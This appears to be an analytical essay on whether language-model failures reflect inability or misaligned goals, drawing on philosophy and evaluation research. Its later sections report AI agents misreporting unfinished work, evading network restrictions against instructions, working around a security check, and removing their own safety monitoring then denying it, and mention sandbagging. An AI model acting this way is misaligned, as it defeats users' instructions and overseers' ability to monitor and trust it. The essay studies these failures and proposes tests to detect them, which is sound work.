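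A model may fail a task it is able to do, just as an expert might make mistakes because the room is dark. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Firestone pointed out in 2020 that when humans are compared with machines, the same test conditions may hold one back more than the other. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of two models should therefore give each one the conditions that suit it best. Copying tests that turn off written reasoning measure performance without it, so a model that fails them may still be able to copy.

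Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. A model is trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest a test:

- The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task.
- The output should stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 and the same answer when "plus" replaces the symbol. If the prompt had told it to answer 57 to every question, it would also answer 57 for 24 + 34, so trying to add would be a poor explanation of its answer.

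This test gives sensible results for some simple failures. When Gemini 3.7 Flash gave counts that were exactly 100 too low, its answers still followed the last two digits of the true count, so it was trying to count and failing. GPT-4, by contrast, decoded "chanted" as "changed". It would have given the same output if the word in the message had been "changed", even though the correct answer would have been different, so producing a likely sentence explains that answer better than decoding does.

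The test works badly for long runs of one letter. Suppose a model is asked to copy a run of b's but can't tell 300 from 301. Adding a letter changes the correct answer but not the model's output, so the test implies that the model isn't trying to copy, even though it may be trying and unable to detect the change.

This mistake could make the model seem better at copying than it is. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the answers on which a model isn't trying, then calculates how often it succeeds on the rest, so it could discard the failures on long runs and keep the successes on shorter strings. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs, and suggest looking inside the network in such cases. For copying, a researcher could check whether the network's internal vectors differ between a run of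 300 letters and one of 301. If they are identical at the point where the copy should end, the network cannot stop in the right place for both lengths.

Harding and Sharadin also accept that their test can't separate two aims that would produce the same output in every situation, and that for very specific tasks any change to the input may matter, which leaves no irrelevant change to test.

Their definition helps explain what different methods of improving a model do. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to try the intended task. Step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. Training on human ratings mostly changes how often a model tries. For example, it makes hate speech rarer without removing the model's ability to write it, since some prompts or a little further training can bring the hate speech back.

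Even if a fine-tuned model counts as a new model, an ability that appears after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Wen and colleagues' largest language model learned to copy lopsided strings of limited length after training on 200,000 examples. That is a lot for such a simple task, so it's hard to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or created a new one.

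Philosophers have long known of an objection to definitions like this. Suppose training were so effective that no prompt could make a model try to write hate speech. We would probably say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that there is a definite answer to whether a language model would succeed if it tried. They also offer an amendment, which requires that the model have an available action that would lead to success if tried. How available an action is depends on how likely the model is to produce an output that counts as doing it. Philosophers disagree about whether amendments of this kind work, and this one again raises the question of how likely the output must be.

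### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may use only part of an ability, so instead of asking whether a model is trying, researchers can ask how much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it from three average scores on a task:

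goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so two blocks chosen at random give a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 17 centimetres by making full use of its abilities but averages 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

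The measure accounts for weak abilities. Another model that also averages 16 centimetres scores 1 if that is the best it could do given how badly it measures blocks. A model that builds at random scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the model can do.

Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately to estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its capabilities. In the tower task, the model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The team first asked each model to estimate the height of just one block, and recorded its errors. A program then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times to find the average height of the tower the model should have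 been able to build.

The other tasks used the same approach:

- **Dividing blocks.** The model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- **Planning and building.** The model also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and one status message in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Everything together.** The model had to measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers.

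Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, particularly those that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then went ahead without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by far less than the likely error in either, so they couldn't show which block was taller.

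Most models stopped measuring too early and built worse towers than they could have. Everitt and colleagues also found that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop in performance. This is fairly good evidence that the models had an ability they didn't fully use.

Encouragement had a limited effect, though the team tested it only on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the two-block tower task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially when there were five blocks. The team judged that even with encouragement, the model's towers were far from what it could have built. This is a little surprising, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most goal-directed models overall, and the main results couldn't rule out that both were fully goal-directed.

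These results date from March and April 2025, when the team tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The team also tried models trained to reason at length, but they often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. No one seems to have published a replication on newer models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) follows an agent as it moves through grid worlds towards a goal. The agent's performance depended on how hard the task was but not on changes irrelevant to the goal, which is roughly the pattern Harding and Sharadin test for. However, objects that resembled a goal but had nothing to do with the task sometimes influenced the agent. The model's internal activity encoded where the agent and the goal were. Before the model reasoned, this activity also encoded longer plans, and afterwards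 it encoded more about the next move. This suggests that internal evidence could help to show what an agent is aiming at, although it doesn't measure how much of its ability the agent uses.

Everitt and colleagues' formula could give misleading results for simple tasks like copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model copies 20-letter pieces correctly 99% of the time. If copying 300 letters were just copying 15 such pieces, the model should succeed about 86% of the time. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, and random output never succeeds, the formula gives a goal-directedness score of 0.40 / 0.86, or about 0.47. But a long copy also requires the model to keep its place, which the short pieces barely test, so the low score could come entirely from inability.

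The formula works only if the parts of a task cover every ability the whole task requires. Everitt and colleagues recognize that a model must also understand how the parts fit together, and they found that their models nearly always did, though for some tasks they had to add a hint to the prompt. They also point out that they measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A model whose training favoured short replies or quick work might take fewer measurements for that reason. A model that deliberately underperformed on the separate parts as well could look fully goal-directed, because the researchers would underestimate its abilities.

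### Is careless work misalignment?

Similar questions come up when AI agents do real work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that many of the agents' failures are cases of misalignment. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often stopped early, said they had finished, and played down problems in their work.

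In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they checked the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

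This seems to satisfy much of the Codex test. The model could tell, at least when asked, that its work wasn't what Greenblatt had requested. He also got much more complete work by using checklists, splitting projects into smaller tasks and having other AI agents review the results, so the models could do more than they did by default. They were most likely to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded work that looked successful.

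The evidence isn't conclusive. Splitting a project into smaller tasks makes it harder to skip parts, but it also makes the project easier. A model that admits to unfinished work when asked may have noticed the problem only because the question made it check again. A reader replying on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that a model that misrepresents its work can be hard to tell from one that can't assess its work accurately. Greenblatt accepts that some of his examples may be partly failures of ability. He also doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging his work.

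To separate some of these explanations, an experimenter could give a model the same task many times and vary only whether the prompt indicates that someone will check a particular part. If the model does that part well when the prompt mentions a check and skips it otherwise, inability can't be the explanation. If it makes the same mistakes either way, carelessness becomes less likely.

Ozy Brennan's essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned to shoot anyone in a hat because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. Brennan counts the second case as misalignment and considers it more dangerous, because a drone that aims well will hit the wrong people on purpose. The essay gives similar explanations for models that invent facts or flatter users. These models can write "I don't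 know" or disagree, but training rewarded them for guessing and agreeing.

The Codex test leaves it unclear whether the drone in the example is misaligned. The drone could have held its fire, but it may never have learned to tell soldiers from children in hats. If a little extra training would teach it the difference only by adding a new ability, the test doesn't show misalignment. Flattery is a better example of misalignment under this test, because a model that can recognize a false statement in one conversation may agree with it in another.

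A commenter on Brennan's essay objected that the concept of misalignment had become too loose. If every departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, then so is an ordinary software bug, and the word no longer picks out the risk of a machine that works against people. The Codex test answers part of this objection, because a faulty calculator usually cannot detect which answer the user wants. But the test still counts an unwanted em dash as misalignment. This broad use of the word can fairly cover a lot of careless work, but showing that a model was working against its user would require separate evidence.

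## What mistakes can and cannot reveal about goals

A wrong output can come from a wrong goal or from a poor way of pursuing the right one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell which. The paper is about people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn by watching them, but the proof covers language models too.

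### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation, and represents the goal. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains the agent's skill as well as its biases and blunders. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, then a planner and a reward function together explain the agent when

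p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner's output need not depend on the reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

Suppose a model has to copy 300 b's and writes 280. At least four explanations fit:

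- The model wants to write 280 b's and does so perfectly.
- It wants to write 300 but loses its place.
- It wants to avoid writing 300 but plans perversely. It aims for whatever serves this goal worst, and loses its place on the way.
- It has no goal, and its machinery just produces 280 b's.

Let p be the planner that loses its place, and let R be the reward function paired with it. The perverse planner, −p, treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, and it is paired with −R. The second explanation therefore differs from the first only by two minus signs. Since (−p)(−R) = p(R), both explanations predict the same output in every situation, even though the perverse planner sounds absurd.

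Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A short program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains.
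2. Some absurd pairs need only a few lines more than the policy. One of them gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. Such pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Adding the two minus signs also takes very little code, so wanting 300 and wanting to avoid 300 are about equally simple.
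4. A sensible pair has to specify where the agent goes wrong and by how much. In people, for example, an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for a product, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation is therefore probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language that makes a chosen explanation short. The last step is a conjecture.

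Yet people attribute goals to each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against assuming that an agent which fails to reach an achievable goal must have wanted to fail.

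### Narrowing the choice for one wrong copy

With a few such assumptions, experiments can rule out many explanations. The table shows what three explanations of the 280 b's predict will happen when the task changes.

| Change to the task | The model wants 280 letters | It wants short replies | It wants an exact copy but loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 200 b's | Writes 280 | Writes 200 or fewer | Makes smaller errors, in either direction |
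| Ask for 300 random letters | Writes 280 | Stops early | Copies them correctly |
| Number the b's in the input | Writes 280 | Still stops early | Copies much more accurately |
| Warn that short copies will be rejected | Writes 280 | Writes more | Changes little |

The evidence on leading models mostly fits the last column. They copy random letters well, and Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 b's, which would be unlikely if it had a goal of keeping replies short.

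Examining the network's internal state can narrow down the possible explanations further. If its vectors clearly mark the right stopping point and the model stops early anyway, it hasn't lost track of its position, although a fault later in the network could still be the cause.

The theorem still holds. A model whose goal was to copy random letters exactly but to write 280 b's instead of 300 would produce the same outputs. To rule out that goal, we have to assume that the goal doesn't change with the letters in the string, and that the planner generally works towards the goal rather than against it.

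Researchers can study a network's planner separately from its goals, which they can rarely do with a person. Guo and colleagues, for example, eliminated small networks' errors on long runs by changing how the networks handled position. Observing behaviour alone wouldn't have provided this evidence about the planner. Researchers still have to work out which parts of a network are the goal and which are the planner, because the weights aren't labelled that way.

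### Predicting with goals, explaining with mechanisms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks a more practical question, which is when it's useful to attribute goals to something. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do:

- **The physical stance** uses the state of its parts and the laws of nature.
- **The design stance** uses knowledge of its program and assumes that the program runs as designed.
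- **The intentional stance** treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win, then works out the best move.

An opponent usually has to use the intentional stance, because the other two take far too much calculation. Dennett calls anything we can predict this way an intentional system, and he doesn't think we first have to settle whether it "really" has beliefs and desires.

Predictions of this kind allow for mistakes. Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, over nine hundred would answer 35. A few might mishear, refuse to cooperate or make a slip of the tongue. These exceptions correspond to three of the ways a model can fail: it may not receive the information it needs, it may be aiming at something else, or it may slip.

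We need a different stance to explain breakdowns. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that we can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its design, but we need physics to predict what it will do when full of liquid helium. Similarly, the goal of copying lets us predict 300 b's, but not 280 or 79,984. To understand those outputs, we have to look at how attention averages over identical tokens.

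Dennett doesn't specify how often a system can fail before we should stop attributing the goal to it. In his account, we start by assuming that the system is rational and make exceptions as we discover its flaws. Each exception makes predictions more cumbersome, until predicting from the system's design works better.

A high failure rate alone doesn't show that a model isn't trying to copy a string. The chance of guessing a string of 1,000 letters, each an a or a b chosen by a coin flip, is about 1 in 10^301. If a model copied such strings correctly only once in a hundred tries, assuming it was trying to copy would still predict its output far better than chance. Even its wrong copies would probably resemble the original. On long runs of one letter, though, that assumption does little to help us predict where the model will stop, and knowing the mechanism helps more.

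The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks Dennett relies too heavily on ideal rationality, and in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) he proposes keeping the general approach without that ideal. The uneven abilities of language models give some support to his complaint. An ideally rational system that copied random letters correctly would also copy a run of b's correctly, so assuming rationality leads to the wrong prediction where the task looks easiest.

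Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to turn Dennett's idea into a number. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward function and then a policy that nearly maximizes it:

G = P(policy, if generated from a reward function) / P(policy, if picked at random)

Suppose both ways of producing a policy are equally likely beforehand. If a trained classifier gives a 90% chance that a policy came from a reward function, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A stricter version uses only reward functions that give rewards in a few situations. This excludes the absurd goal of doing whatever the agent does, because that goal gives a reward in every situation. Requiring the policy to nearly maximize its reward also excludes perverse planners. The measure avoids the limit set by the theorem by making the kind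 of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said were needed.

Under those assumptions, an agent with a clear goal but poor skills could score low. The tests so far are also preliminary. In small artificial worlds, high-scoring policies tended to keep moving and reach more places. In language models, the classifier could detect whether fine-tuning had scored one token per text or all of them, but that falls far short of identifying a goal.

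Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a condition that helps with copying, which is that a goal should account for behavior that no single mechanism explains. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees, but a single mechanism explains everything it does. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and we are unlikely to find one mechanism that unites them all. Attributing a goal to the animal therefore explains something that a description of its mechanisms would miss.

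By this standard, a network that copies only by matching context is more like the thermostat, while a model that can also number the letters, write a program, or check its copy and start again is more like the animal. GPT-5 used a program to name colours in the Stroop test, which is a small piece of evidence that it is more like the animal. Tests of copying without tools remove most of the alternative routes, so failures on them reveal little about which of the two a model resembles.

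### Which rule is the model following?

An argument in the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein implies that no record of right and wrong answers, however long, would show which rule a model is following.

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. So when they work out 68 + 57, their past sums don't show that they ought to answer 125 rather than 5.

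Counting raises the same problem. Claude Fable 5 became unreliable after 317 items. It may have been following the rule "count the items" and making mistakes, or following the rule "count up to 317, then give some other number" and making hardly any. We can't tell from the wrong answers which rule it was following, because whether an answer is a mistake depends on which rule we assume.

One reply is that a person means addition if they are disposed to give the sum. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make certain mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If dispositions defined the rule, a person's regular mistakes would count as correct answers under some strange rule. That rule would resemble the absurd reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann use in their proof, which rewards the agent for everything it does.

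Kripke also considers machines such as calculators, which can break down. In his view, the designer's intentions determine which outputs are malfunctions. This view is hard to apply to a language model because nobody designed its procedure for copying or counting. Developers do intend models to follow instructions, but the standard that makes 280 b's a mistake still comes from us and the user's request, and nothing inside the network has to represent that standard.

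Under Kripke's own solution, which many scholars doubt Wittgenstein would have accepted, we say that someone is adding if their answers agree with ours often enough and they generally accept correction. A model can pass much of this test, but its willingness to accept correction is weak evidence that it is adding, because training may also have taught it to agree with users who are wrong.

In practice, we have reason to prefer the ordinary rule. A model's counting limit can change with the symbol that separates the items, so a strange rule would need a different limit for each symbol. A limited ability to keep count explains this more naturally. But our preference for the more natural explanation is an assumption that the model's answers don't establish, and a sceptic could reject it.

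### What human slips have in common with these errors

People also do things they didn't want to do. The psychologist Donald Norman distinguished slips, in which someone has the right intention but does something else, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. In one kind of slip, the capture error, a habit takes over from a less familiar action that begins the same way. In one of Norman's examples, someone counting pages at a photocopier continued after ten with "jack, queen, king", having recently played cards.

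James Reason, who studied slips by asking people to keep diaries of them, described many as "strong but wrong", meaning that the action would have been right in the usual situation but not in this one. A model makes the same kind of error when it changes "recieved" to "received" or "chanted" to "changed", or when it solves the traditional version of an altered puzzle.

We know that the person at the photocopier wanted to count the pages because they had started doing so, were surprised to hear themselves say "jack", and presumably went back and counted again. This behavior, rather than the slip itself, is our evidence of their goal, and it is why nobody concludes that they wanted to list playing cards or had no goal.

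Models sometimes provide evidence of this sort. In Dai and Fan's study, the model that dismissed its own count to 1,000 as a simulation seemed to notice that it had drifted from the task. This evidence is weaker than what we have about a person, because written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the answer. A model that answers without reasoning can't go back and correct a letter.

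People also usually make slips when they are thinking about something else, and paying attention prevents many of them. Reminders have less effect on some models. Jang and colleagues reminded Qwen3-32B to follow altered questions as written, but it still got most of the questions wrong where it had recognized the change. If a person still made the same error that often after a clear reminder, the cause would seem to be something other than a lapse of attention.

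### Four views of what the failures mean

Some critics think language models have no goals. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which puts words together according to statistical patterns without any intention to communicate. They based this on how the models learn, not on their mistakes. Patel and colleagues came closer to arguing from failures when they concluded from the Stroop test that transformers lack a dedicated mechanism for maintaining a goal.

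Failures alone can't show that language models lack goals, because people who have goals also lose control of their actions when they make slips. Some successes are also hard to explain if models lack goals. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues encouraged it. A critic could reply that some mechanism in the network explains this without goals. But Dennett expects a mechanism behind every intentional system, including people, so finding one wouldn't show that the model had no goals.

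A different view is that the model's real goal is to predict text. Chen and colleagues described Codex in much this way. This view fits the decoded ciphers well, because the wrong answers were sentences likely to occur in text.

The idea that the model wants to predict text explains the long copies badly. When a document contains a request for an exact copy of a string, followed by the copy, the copy is probably right in most cases, because people copy text with computers. A good predictor would therefore write 300 b's and stop. To explain why the model wrote 79,984, we still have to say that it lost its place, and that would explain the error equally well if the model wanted to copy the string.

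Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward changes a network's habits of computation without necessarily becoming something the network pursues. A model that wanted its predictions to be accurate might steer a conversation towards text that was easy to predict. Ordinary copying errors are not evidence that models do this, because we would also expect a model to fill in likely words from habit alone.

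Others would say that failures tell us nothing about goals. Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis supports part of this view. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a lack of ability doesn't tell us what a system wants. RobertM's point that consistent errors can come from inability also gives the view some support.

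This is nearly right about a single error but too strong about a pattern of results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a preference for short replies would copy 3,000 random letters in full half the time, while a model that only loses its place in repetitive text would copy them in full 98% of the time. If the attempts were independent, ten full copies in a row would favour the second explanation by (0.98/0.5)^10, or about 840 to 1. Successes can reveal as much about a goal as mistakes do. The theorem doesn't justify ignoring such evidence, because the comparison is between two specific explanations, not all conceivable ones.

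The remaining view is that models have goals that apply only in some contexts. In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope proposed one such theory, called shard theory, in which training produces many separate influences on a system's decisions. Each influence becomes active in situations like those that strengthened it.

This view fits more of the evidence than the others do. Qwen3 models followed altered conditions much less often with reasoning on, and ChatGPT's goblins appeared mostly, though not only, with the personality whose training had rewarded them. Neither a single fixed goal nor the absence of any goal explains these differences well.

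However, researchers could use this view to explain any failure by assigning it to a new context with its own goal. That would again amount to a reward function that rewards whatever the model does. To test the view, they would have to specify the contexts in advance and then correctly predict behaviour on new tasks. Some results suggest that the contexts may be very small. Changing the first word of a model's reasoning can change its answer, and a goal that depended on that word would be of little use for prediction.

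### The network and the character it plays

People who hold these views can also misunderstand each other, because "the model" may refer to a network or to a character in the text it writes. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a network trained only to predict text to the laws of physics. The laws determine how everything in a world behaves, but they don't have the aims of the people in it. Similarly, a network could write a convincing conversation between a doctor and a thief without wanting to cure or rob anyone.

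In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related idea, describing a chatbot as playing a role. Their example was the game of twenty questions. An honest player picks an object at the start. A chatbot may say that it has picked one, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. No single object was ever fixed in the network, although the character it was playing had claimed to have one in mind.

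A failed copy can similarly come from the character or the network. The assistant may be a character who wants to return exactly 300 b's, while the network that generates its reply can't keep track of 300 identical tokens. The assistant can then want 300 b's even if the network has no goal about the number.

An error can also come from the character a network is writing. A network writing a story about a child who can't yet count may deliberately give the child the wrong total. Codex's buggy code may have been a milder example, since the earlier code in the prompt looked like a careless programmer's. Changing the character should help distinguish these errors from limits of the network. If a model stops making a mistake when it plays a meticulous clerk, the network was able to avoid the mistake all along. If the mistake remains, a limit of the network becomes a more likely cause, because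 a character can't count better than the network that writes its lines.

The distinction between a character's aims and the network's tendencies is clearest in networks that have only learned to predict text. Later training rewards a model for finishing tasks and gives it a fairly consistent assistant character, which may make the two hard to tell apart.

Harmful goals can also be dangerous when they belong only to a character. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a chatbot playing a character that fears for its survival could do real damage if it could send emails or use other tools. Anyone affected by those actions would have little reason to care whether the network shared the fear.

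### Does failing to count make a model harmless?

A model that can't count may still be able to pursue a harmful aim successfully, because pursuing that aim may not require the same abilities as the tasks the model fails.

Unreliability sometimes limits the plans a model can carry out. A single error spoils a plan that has to remain secret at every step, just as it spoils an exact copy of a long text, so unreliable models should be bad at such plans.

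Unlike copying, some other aims, such as finding a weakness in a computer system, often need only one success. If an attempt works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 87%. The chance would be lower if attempts fail for the same reason each time, as real ones may. An agent can also learn from its failed attempts, and it can write a program for anything that requires exact counting.

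OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. On another task, researchers told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the task's own instructions for participants, which were to submit results to a public website. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access.

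The instruction to post only to Slack was about as simple as an instruction to copy a string, and the model didn't follow it, even though the task didn't require keeping track of 300 identical letters. Earlier models gave up on publishing the result when they met the same obstacle, so their limited persistence and skill hid how they might behave once they could get past it. Incompetence is least reliable as evidence of harmlessness when developers are trying to improve the missing ability.

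Incompetence may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. A model that has lost track of a restriction may do harm without a harmful aim, much as one that has lost track of its position writes too many b's.

Forgetting doesn't explain every case. In another incident, the model wrote in its reasoning and in messages to the user that it was working around a security check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regards behaviour like this as a classic alignment failure, in which a system completes its task in a way that the user obviously wouldn't want. A model can do this without any aim beyond the task, because gaining access to a blocked system is useful for many goals, including harmless ones.

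Training could produce such persistence without anyone intending it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on an earlier incident. Bengio thinks scoring programs failed to detect cheating by OpenAI's agents and rewarded it, which made the agents more likely to cheat again.

The cases OpenAI described in October are harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had to move a program to a new system and removed the program's safety monitoring to match an example. It then told the user it hadn't removed the monitoring. Its main error was copying the example too faithfully, which removed something people needed. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The agent may have deliberately concealed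 the removal, or it may have described its own work poorly.

Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI plans to investigate whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or had "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". OpenAI will use paired tests, run agents repeatedly from the same point and examine their internal activity.

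A paired test could give an agent two versions of the same job. In one, the example the agent is told to match lacks a safety monitor, and in the other it lacks an equally important component unrelated to oversight. An agent that copies too literally should remove the two components about equally often, whereas one that is avoiding oversight should remove the monitor more often.
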